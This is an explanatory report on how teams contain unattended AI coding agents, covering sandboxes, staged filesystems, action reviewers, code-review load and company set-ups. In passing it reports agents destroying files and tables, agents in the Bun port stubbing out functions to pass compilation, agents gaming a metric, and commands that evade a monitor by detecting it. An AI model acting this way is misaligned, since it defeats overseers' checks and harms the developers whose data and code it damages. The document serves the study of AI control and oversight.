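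Most developers already have Git, and a commit made just before the agent starts gives them a point to return to. The agent can also work on a separate copy, either a second clone of the repository or a Git worktree, which is an extra folder with its own branch. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git skips the files a project tells it to ignore, which often include sensitive ones such as `.env`. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete. A worktree shares that history with the original folder, so a full clone is safer, and a copy on a server is safer still.

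Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots of whole folders, including files that Git ignores. They keep the old data when a program changes a file, so they don't have to copy the whole folder first. But they don't distinguish between the agent's changes and anyone else's. If the developer writes documentation in the same folder while the agent works, rolling back the folder discards the documentation along with the agent's changes. The developer's files also have to be on a disk that uses one of these filesystems, which may mean moving them.

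A staged filesystem puts the agent's changes in a separate store until somebody accepts them, so the original files stay intact even if the developer forgets to review the changes. Linux's OverlayFS can do this, but it copies a file's entire contents when the agent renames it. It also keeps only one combined set of changes, so being able to undo a single command requires a new layer for every command. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, OverlayFS failed after about 50 layers.

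Restoring a snapshot of a whole virtual machine can also undo changes to system settings, installed packages and a test database running inside it. But it discards any good work done since the snapshot, even if the developer only wanted to undo one bad command. In a cloud session, the developer often doesn't need to restore anything, because they can abandon the agent's branch and start again on a fresh machine.

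### What no snapshot can take back

Restoring a computer doesn't affect anything that has already left it. If an agent emails a customer, rolling back the disk removes the agent's record of the email but leaves the customer's copy. If the agent leaks a password, the developer can cancel it but can't retrieve data that somebody has already used it to take.

Changes to an outside service have the same problem. Restoring the computer that ran the PocketOS agent wouldn't have brought back the company's database, because the database was on Railway's servers.

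Boyang Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, suggests reversing such changes with a second request, called a compensating transaction. For example, if an agent rents a cloud server and a later step fails, the sandbox could ask the provider to shut the server down. This works only if the original action can be reversed. A sent email can't be, and a deleted database can be restored only if somebody kept a backup.

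Merging a pull request can also start changes that Git can't reverse. Once the team deploys a faulty version of `auth.ts`, reverting the code stops new damage but doesn't repair customer records that the faulty version has altered. The team has to prevent all these effects beforehand, through network limits, narrower credentials or a person's approval.

### Rolling back commands that fail

Yan built a prototype that treats each command like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no changes behind. It runs read-only commands immediately and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. Before running any other command, it copies the workspace. It restores the copy if the command returns an error and deletes it otherwise.

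In a small test with a 250 MB Python project, the prototype restored the workspace after all 20 failures and blocked all 20 destructive commands. The agent used a tiny language model with about 26 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence of how the prototype would work with a capable agent.

Yan puts the added delay at 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction, but the published timings imply about 39%. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Copying the workspace caused most of the delay, so the delay would be longer for a larger project. Yan suggests that ZFS snapshots could be faster.

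A more serious weakness is that the prototype relies on commands to report failure. A command that does what the agent asked normally reports no error, even if the agent asked for the wrong thing. If the agent deletes the developer's uncommitted work, the deletion succeeds, and the prototype then discards the copy that could have restored it. This design helps clean up after a half-finished installation, but it offers little protection against overeager agents.

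### Staging changes for a person to accept

YoloFS, the staged filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, covers the whole disk. Every command the agent runs has to go through it, so it doesn't depend on error reports. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and records the change in a journal. At the end of the session, the developer sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and only the developer can decide whether to apply the changes to the real files.

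YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a summary of what changed. An agent that notices an unexpected deletion can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else.

Because undoing can't help once a secret has leaked, YoloFS controls reading separately. By default, it prompts the user before a command opens files in the home folder. For example, if a package's build script tries to read an SSH key, the user sees the exact file, not just the build command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request, so an unattended run can continue. The final review also lists the blocked reads, which a pull request wouldn't show.

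Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8, without being told to look for problems.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes but accepted them as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent considered this normal. The real files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the deletion for the user to review.

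The test didn't include any users, so it shows that a person could have rejected those three changes, but not whether anyone would have. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion is much easier to spot there than among hundreds of changed files.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% compared with 98%), and it needed the user 0.4 times per task on average instead of 0.9. Codex in its ordinary sandbox also averaged 0.4, so staging had no advantage over it on this measure. YoloFS barely slowed file operations. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

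### Trying a command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?*, the paper that paired dangerous tasks with safe twins, proposes a system called Caper that doesn't leave the judgment to the agent. It works in five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network turned off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
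3. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of sensitive files such as `.env`.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with the command `make migrate`. The command also dropped three tables, which nobody could have known from its text. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

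The researchers expanded the YoloFS set to 102 dangerous tasks and also used SABER, a set of 682 tasks, including some that involve leaked credentials and weakened security settings. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

| | Extended YoloFS tasks | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| **No approval** | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| **Claude Code's auto mode** | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| **YoloFS** | 35.3% | 21.2% |
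| **Caper** | 7.8% | 6.7% |

YoloFS did worse than Caper on the first set mainly because the agent often failed to reverse the damage. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. A person reviewing the staged changes might have rejected some of the harmful ones. On SABER, YoloFS was no safer than having no approval at all, since the difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

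On the first set, Caper stopped a necessary command in only 1% of the safe twins. When the same model had to predict a command's effects from the code instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Running the command therefore helps mainly by showing which commands are harmless.

The extra caution lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6% with Caper. Running the command in the sandbox added about half a second when Caper allowed it and 1.5 seconds when it didn't. The model's decision usually added about another three seconds.

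Caper can't safely test a command whose purpose is to change an outside service. A deployment to a real staging server would fail with the network off, and Caper couldn't undo it with the network on. A malicious program could also detect the test and do its damage later. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper, so the low harm rates may not hold against one.

### Can reviewers keep up?

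A person still has to read whatever the agent submits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people manage to do this. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that adopted Cursor and Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

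By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one person reviewed it** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human reviewer wrote a comment** | About 39% | About 21% |
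| **A person approved it without comment** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **An AI tool reviewed it** | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. By these figures, roughly nine times as many received no human review.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have given about as much detailed feedback as before, and the additional work was approved without comment or got no human review.

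The company's code showed no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and a hidden flaw in a login check might not lead to a reversal for months.

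The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, and many of its repositories were new, so the increase in output was probably larger than most companies would see. The study also covers all AI-assisted work, not only unattended runs.

Reviews are often missing in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although a project would normally have more reason to check a stranger's work.

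The evidence is mixed on how much effort it takes people to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong, Noei and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

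When reviewers can't keep up, a team can either let changes wait or check them less. Research by He and colleagues found that teams mostly checked less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It found that people who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but published only 30% more releases. Changes waiting for review may explain some of that gap.

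Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still perform, including reviewing pull requests and launching products. Their data can't show how much of it comes from review alone. Developers may also have used AI to write code they never meant to release.

### What an automated code reviewer adds

AI review tools filled much of the gap at the company He and colleagues studied. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own review tool, which by October 2025 was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI. The tool comments on finished code, whereas Auto-review decides whether an action may go ahead.

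Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the diff. OpenAI's reviewer can also read the rest of the repository and run the code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. For example, a change to `auth.ts` might break a payment page that calls it, and a reviewer that sees only the changed lines would probably miss that.

OpenAI chose to let the tool miss more problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. It is meant to comment only when the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the expected harm of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers would ignore or turn off a noisier tool, which makes sense given how people respond to frequent permission prompts. But because the tool misses more problems, developers can't treat the absence of comments as a sign that the code is safe.

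The tool commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. That suggests many of the comments were useful, though authors sometimes accept an unnecessary suggestion to get a change approved. The figures don't measure how many problems the tool missed.

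The same model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may overlook the same mistakes in both roles. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less computing time. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code in practice, but they warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

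### Has approval fatigue gone, or has it moved?

Some of it has probably moved to the pull request. Silent approvals doubled as reviewers handled more requests without giving more written feedback, which resembles the way people answer permission prompts. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, just as a careful user can approve nearly every prompt. He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving them without checking.

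None of these studies measured fatigue directly. Researchers could test for it better by planting known flaws in some pull requests, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among prompts, and comparing how often reviewers caught them early and late in the day.

Even if the fatigue has only moved from approving commands to reviewing code, the developer is better off in some ways. A pull request can wait until somebody has time to read it, and it arrives with test results and a complete diff. A tired reviewer can often reverse a bad change after approving it, but a user who approves the wrong command may lose a database immediately. Reversing a change doesn't undo harm that a flaw did before anyone noticed it, such as when a hole in a login check lets an intruder copy customer records.

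He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go ahead without a human reviewer, and track the code that people no longer read. The team behind `auth.ts` might let the automated reviewer approve changes to documentation but require a person to read anything that affects logins, payments or deployment. If its agents produce more of those changes than people can read carefully, the team would have to run fewer agents or let the changes wait.

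## How do the heaviest users run coding agents unattended?

Stripe and Ramp give each unattended agent its own cloud machine. OpenAI combines an action reviewer with a sandbox that its staff can't turn off, and several other companies mention only the reviewer. Most of these runs end in a pull request that a person reviews. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from firms that sell to them, and it includes little about failures.

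### OpenAI locks the settings its staff use

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its employees run Codex. They use it for ordinary development work in the desktop app, on the command line or in a code editor, and administrators set its limits centrally.

Some of these settings are requirements, which users can't override. In OpenAI's published example, the requirements permit only two sandbox modes, read-only and `workspace-write`, so an employee can't switch to Full Access. OpenAI had reason to lock this, because eight days earlier Trębacz and colleagues had reported that some staff were writing very broad command rules, including one that in effect removed every restriction. The example doesn't show a similar lock on the rules that employees write for themselves.

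The example also makes the whole `~/development` folder writable. An employee who keeps every project there gets fewer interruptions, but an agent working on one project can damage the others.

Network access goes through a managed proxy. It allows expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains, and blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Unfamiliar domains need approval. Web searches return only pages that OpenAI has already cached.

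Command rules let a few common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. The example rules cover commands that view pull requests on GitHub or inspect a computing cluster, but not commands that change them. Other rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Logins for Codex and its connected tools stay in the operating system's keyring. Employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which records their Codex activity.

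By the end of April, sessions using Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (units of text) that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI. They may have been less than half of all sessions, since long unattended runs use more tokens than short conversations.

OpenAI also uses Codex's logs to investigate alerts. Suppose the security software on an employee's laptop reports that Codex has opened an unusual connection. The alert doesn't show why, so a separate AI agent reads Codex's logs, which contain the employee's request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions, and what the network proxy allowed or blocked. The agent gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or caused a real incident. OpenAI doesn't say how often this system has found something serious, or who reviews the code that Codex writes.

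These settings apply to Codex on employees' computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later ran in research evaluations under different controls, so the attack is little evidence of how well the settings work.

### Anthropic accepts a larger blast radius

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now calls that level of access routine and says its developers are more productive because of it.

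Anthropic considers how likely a failure is separately from how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the possible damage. The company accepts this because agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so holding them back now means giving up more useful work.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on numbers that Anthropic doesn't give. If failures become ten times rarer and each one does ten times as much damage, the expected harm stays the same. The kind of damage also matters, because engineers can restart a service that an agent has taken down but may not be able to recover data that it has deleted.

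Anthropic reported in August that auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. The attempted mass shutdown on its computing cluster, described earlier, shows how much depends on auto mode. Anthropic publishes a dev container so that agents can run without approvals, but it doesn't say how many of its own staff work inside one.

Trębacz and colleagues are more cautious about access. They want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees, but wrote in April that agents couldn't yet be trusted with that much access.

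### Four companies that run auto mode

Anthropic names four customers that use auto mode by default for production work. It doesn't say whether any of them also uses a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. Each agent changes the code, measures the result against an evaluation metric, keeps what helps and tries again. In the morning, people review the finished pull requests. An agent told to raise a score may raise it without improving the product, so the reviewers also have to check how it got its result.

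Some runs last much longer than a night. A speaker in Anthropic's *Ramp*, a question-and-answer session with engineers from that company, recalls an agent that looked for performance improvements. After each change went into the code, the agent scheduled itself to start again a day later, when it would have real production data. It repeated this for days, then showed the speaker a chart of the results.

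Adobe uses auto mode to maintain pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages. A loop of agents builds and checks the pages, and engineers receive finished pull requests. The work is repetitive and people can see the result, which makes it a good candidate for delegation. But no engineer can read 30 languages, so the final review probably relies heavily on the agents' own checks.

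Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Since mid-May, auto mode's reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work.

The figure can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's March test, a session of about 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure could therefore come entirely from false alarms, although some of the blocks were probably justified.

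Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, probably including some who rarely write code. An administrator can set this default for everyone in a few minutes, whereas building a separate environment for each task takes engineering work. This may be why auto mode appeals to companies without a large infrastructure team.

### Stripe's minions, from Slack message to pull request

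Stripe, which processes online payments, gives the fullest public account of a company's unattended agents. It calls its agents minions. In the first part of *Minions*, Stripe engineer Alistair Gray explains that they handle requests from Slack conversations, small problems that come up while an engineer is on call, and flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no obvious reason.

A typical run of Stripe's coding agent, called a minion, starts when an engineer tags the minion app in a Slack thread about a change. The minion receives the whole thread and any links in it. Stripe assigns it a devbox, a cloud machine that contains the company's code and running copies of the services under development. Stripe prepares a pool of these machines in advance, so one is ready within 10 seconds.

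The devbox belongs to Stripe's test environment. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, an agent there can't access real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe therefore runs minions with full permissions and no confirmation prompts, and expects any mistake to affect only one replaceable machine.

Minions can also reach beyond the devbox through Toolshed, an internal server with nearly 500 tools that connect to Stripe's own systems and to outside services. Each minion gets a small selection by default, and engineers can add more. Stripe says separate security controls prevent minions from using these tools destructively, but doesn't explain how the controls work. The devbox can't limit what a tool does on another system, so the claim that mistakes stay on one machine depends on those controls too.

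A fixed program, which Stripe calls a blueprint, directs each run. Some steps, such as "Implement task", give the agent a lot of freedom. Others, such as checking the formatting and pushing the changes, are ordinary code with no language model, so the agent can't skip a required check.

After the push, Stripe runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. Some failures have automatic fixes, and the minion gets one more attempt at the rest. The branch then goes back to the engineer, even if tests are still failing. Stripe limits the run to two rounds because tests take time and money, and it thinks further rounds bring diminishing returns. The limit also keeps an agent from working all night on a task it can't complete.

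Finally, the engineer looks at the result and either gives the minion more instructions or opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it, so two people have a chance to reject the code. *Stripe Minions* (Gray, May 2026) describes the same basic process, from a Slack message to a pull request for review.

Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that minions wrote entirely, but unattended work is still a small part of its use of AI. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, its staff created over 57,000 pull requests with AI help in March 2026. At 1,000 to 1,300 a week, minions would have produced about 8% to 10% of that number. This is a rough estimate, because the minion figure counts merged pull requests and the keynote figure counts created ones.

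### Ramp gives its agent an engineer's tools

Ramp, a financial technology company, also starts a separate machine for each session, but it connects its agent to far more. Ramp's *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* describes the agent, Inspect, which runs in a sandboxed virtual machine on the cloud platform Modal, with a database and everything else an engineer would have locally. Inspect is also connected to the services Ramp uses to track errors, monitor performance, run tests and manage feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off).

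Ramp wants its agent, Inspect, to be limited only by the model's intelligence, not by missing tools. Inspect's tool connections let it check its own work. If it fixes a slow page, for example, it can read the performance data, run the tests and send the user a screenshot. Sessions start from saved images of the development environment, which Ramp refreshes every 30 minutes. Staff can run as many sessions as they like, so they can give the same request to several agents and keep the best answer.

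A disposable machine contains damage done on the machine itself, but an agent can still do damage through connected services. Ramp says Inspect queries feature flags, which is harmless. If the same credential also allowed changes, the agent could switch off part of the live product without a pull request. The permissions on each connection therefore determine what damage the agent can do through it. A central team at Ramp decides what agents may access and do, according to *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*, a customer story by Linear, which makes Ramp's project-tracking software.

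Building such an agent needn't take long. Linear reports that three people built the first version of Inspect in two weeks. One of them, Zach Bruggeman, told Modal that he got it running in only a few days. Both companies sell products that Inspect uses, and a first version isn't the same as a system that a whole company can rely on. But renting ready-made sandboxes clearly saves a lot of work.

Inspect creates pull requests on behalf of the person who started the session. ZenML's *Building a Custom Background Coding Agent for Production Software Development* reports that product managers and designers, not only engineers, use it to ship code. When they do, the reviewer may be the first person able to judge the code. According to Linear, Ramp's bottleneck is now reviewing code rather than writing it.

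### StrongDM has nobody read the code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, runs what it calls a software factory. People write specifications and describe the situations the program must handle, then agents write the code, test it and revise it until it passes. StrongDM's *Techniques* rules out both handwritten code and traditional code review. The team judges a program only by its behaviour.

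StrongDM's agents test against replicas of outside services such as Slack and the login provider Okta. The replicas can handle far more requests than the real services would allow, and they give the same results each time. They also improve safety, because if an agent sends a thousand messages to a copy of Slack, no real person receives them. But StrongDM presents the replicas as a way to test programs and doesn't explain how it isolates the agents themselves.

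The weakness is that agents produce both the code and the means of checking it. If a replica gets some detail of Slack's behaviour wrong, the program can pass every test and still fail with the real Slack. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also objects that the law assumes somebody looked at the work, but no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the replicas. If the software harmed a customer, the failure would be hard to trace to anyone's decision.

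The factory is also a small experiment that three engineers started in July 2025. They had working demonstrations by October, but that doesn't show how the software will hold up over several years of changes. A hidden flaw would also do more harm to a company that sells access controls than to most other companies.

### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

The largest well-documented job is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised it from May 3 to May 14, using Claude Code with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025.

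Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and had memory errors that Rust's compiler can often detect. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation into Rust that kept the program's structure and behaviour. He spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The work was split into about 50 workflows, each a loop for one stage, such as translating the files, fixing compiler errors or getting the tests to pass. Up to 64 agents ran at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

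The agents at first shared a single copy of the repository, and within about two minutes they were running Git commands that hid or discarded one another's uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead told the agents never to run those commands, and later split them between four worktrees, with 16 in each. The worktrees separated the agents much less than Stripe's devboxes would have, and nothing he describes would have stopped an agent from running the commands anyway.

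The work ran on a rented Amazon cloud machine. Some of Bun's tests deliberately use up network connections, write gigabytes of data or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner writes that requests alone weren't enough to contain this, so he used Linux features to limit the tests' memory and processor use and isolate their processes from the rest of the machine. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

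Those limits kept the tests from harming the machine, but they didn't protect the outside world from the agents. Sumner doesn't say which permission mode the agents used, what they could reach on the network or what credentials they held. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can do a huge job without approval of each change, but weak evidence about how to contain them.

It wasn't fully unattended either. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed a workflow when something went wrong. At one stage, for example, the agents responded to an instruction to make the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. But he couldn't have read everything as it appeared. The agents made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m. on May 6, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, about 64 a minute over the 11 days.

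Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could check both versions of the program. On Linux alone, there are 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried some commands himself, and compared much of the new code with the old.

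The tests still missed some faults. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the port but broke after it. In one, the agents had translated a check from Zig into a similar-looking check in Rust. Zig runs the check in every build, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, along with any work done inside it. As a result, a feature that updates a web page during development broke for some users, though it still worked in debug builds.

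For a change of this size, 19 known regressions is a good result, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs. Claude Code has included the new version since June 17. Willison (2026) supports this claim with evidence of a then-unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous testing of Bun's parsers with generated input.

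Porting a program is unusually well suited to unattended agents because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, whereas an agent building a new payment feature has no such reference.

### How the set-ups compare

| | Where the agent runs | What it can reach | What stops it | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI staff** | Employees' computers, in a sandbox | Development folders, approved domains | Locked settings, Auto-review | Not stated |
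| **Anthropic staff** | Not stated | Enough to take down an internal service | Auto mode | Not stated |
| **Nuro and Adobe** | Not stated | Not stated | Auto mode | People who review the pull request |
| **Stripe** | One cloud machine per run | Test environment, selected tools | No production access, tool controls, two test rounds | The engineer, then a colleague |
| **Ramp** | One virtual machine per session | Monitoring, feature flags, GitHub, Slack | Access rules from a central team | People who review the pull request |
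| **StrongDM** | Not stated | Replicas of outside services | Not stated | Automated tests |
| **Bun port** | One cloud machine, four shared worktrees | Not stated | Instructions, resource limits on tests | One engineer, after all tests passed |

Stripe's setup comes closest to one that other teams could copy. Each task runs on a disposable machine with no access to production, and ends with automated tests and a pull request. Stripe built these machines, which it calls devboxes, for human engineers long before it had coding agents, because people also needed a safe place to experiment. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for the whole setup at once. It could rent the machines, as Ramp does, but it would have to write tests for its own product, and Stripe has three million of them.

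Those tests make the final review manageable because a reviewer who knows that the old behaviour still works can concentrate on whether the change is a good idea. According to the podcast How I AI, Stripe also uses blue-green deployment, which keeps the previous version available so that engineers can switch users back to it if a release is bad. A team with the same agents and sandbox but without these protections would take more risk.

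A separate machine for each task is useful even when nothing goes wrong. Stripe says that agents sharing an environment waste effort on one another's changes, as happened in the first minutes of the Bun port.

Stripe's minions work without approvals, and the machine they run on makes them safe. An agent in bypass mode on an ordinary laptop also works without approvals, but there is nothing else to stop a mistake. The companies that mention only auto mode are somewhere in between. A reviewer checks most risky actions, but if it misses one, the outcome depends on access controls that the companies haven't described.

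### Do these teams really get more done?

Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say who the comparison group was, how long the comparison lasted, or whether it adjusted for differences between users.

Developers chose auto mode for themselves, so the gap may have existed before they switched. If those who adopted it were already opening ten pull requests a month, while those who kept manual approval were opening eight, auto mode users would open 25% more even if the mode had no effect. This pattern is plausible because the people who use agents most also have the most approval prompts to get rid of.

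Auto mode probably has some real effect, since an agent that doesn't wait for answers can finish more work in the same time, but 25% could be too high or too low. Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing the same users' work before and after August, when it made auto mode the default and many people started using it without having chosen it. That would remove much of the self-selection. Turning the default on for a random half of teams would be better still.

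Even a reliable increase in pull requests wouldn't show that customers got more. Demirer and colleagues, discussed earlier, found a far larger rise in commits than in software releases. A team can also open more pull requests just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Ramp's figures have a similar problem. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) reported that the agent, Inspect, accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the main repositories in January. ZenML says about 40%, and Linear says three in four. Use of Inspect has probably grown quickly, but the figures may also cover different repositories. A share also doesn't show whether Ramp is building more than before or the same amount in a different way.

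At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens for the port cost about $165,000. Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. He also says that his team would never have done the work by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time instead. If so, the port saved no engineering time, but it gave Bun an improvement it would otherwise have gone without.

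None of these companies reports how many runs it abandoned, how many hours people spent reviewing the results, or how often an unattended agent damaged something. Stripe, for example, counts merged pull requests but not the minion runs that produced none. Companies also tend to write about projects that went well, and both of Stripe's posts end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A team deciding whether to copy one of these set-ups could run a small trial and record the failures and review time.
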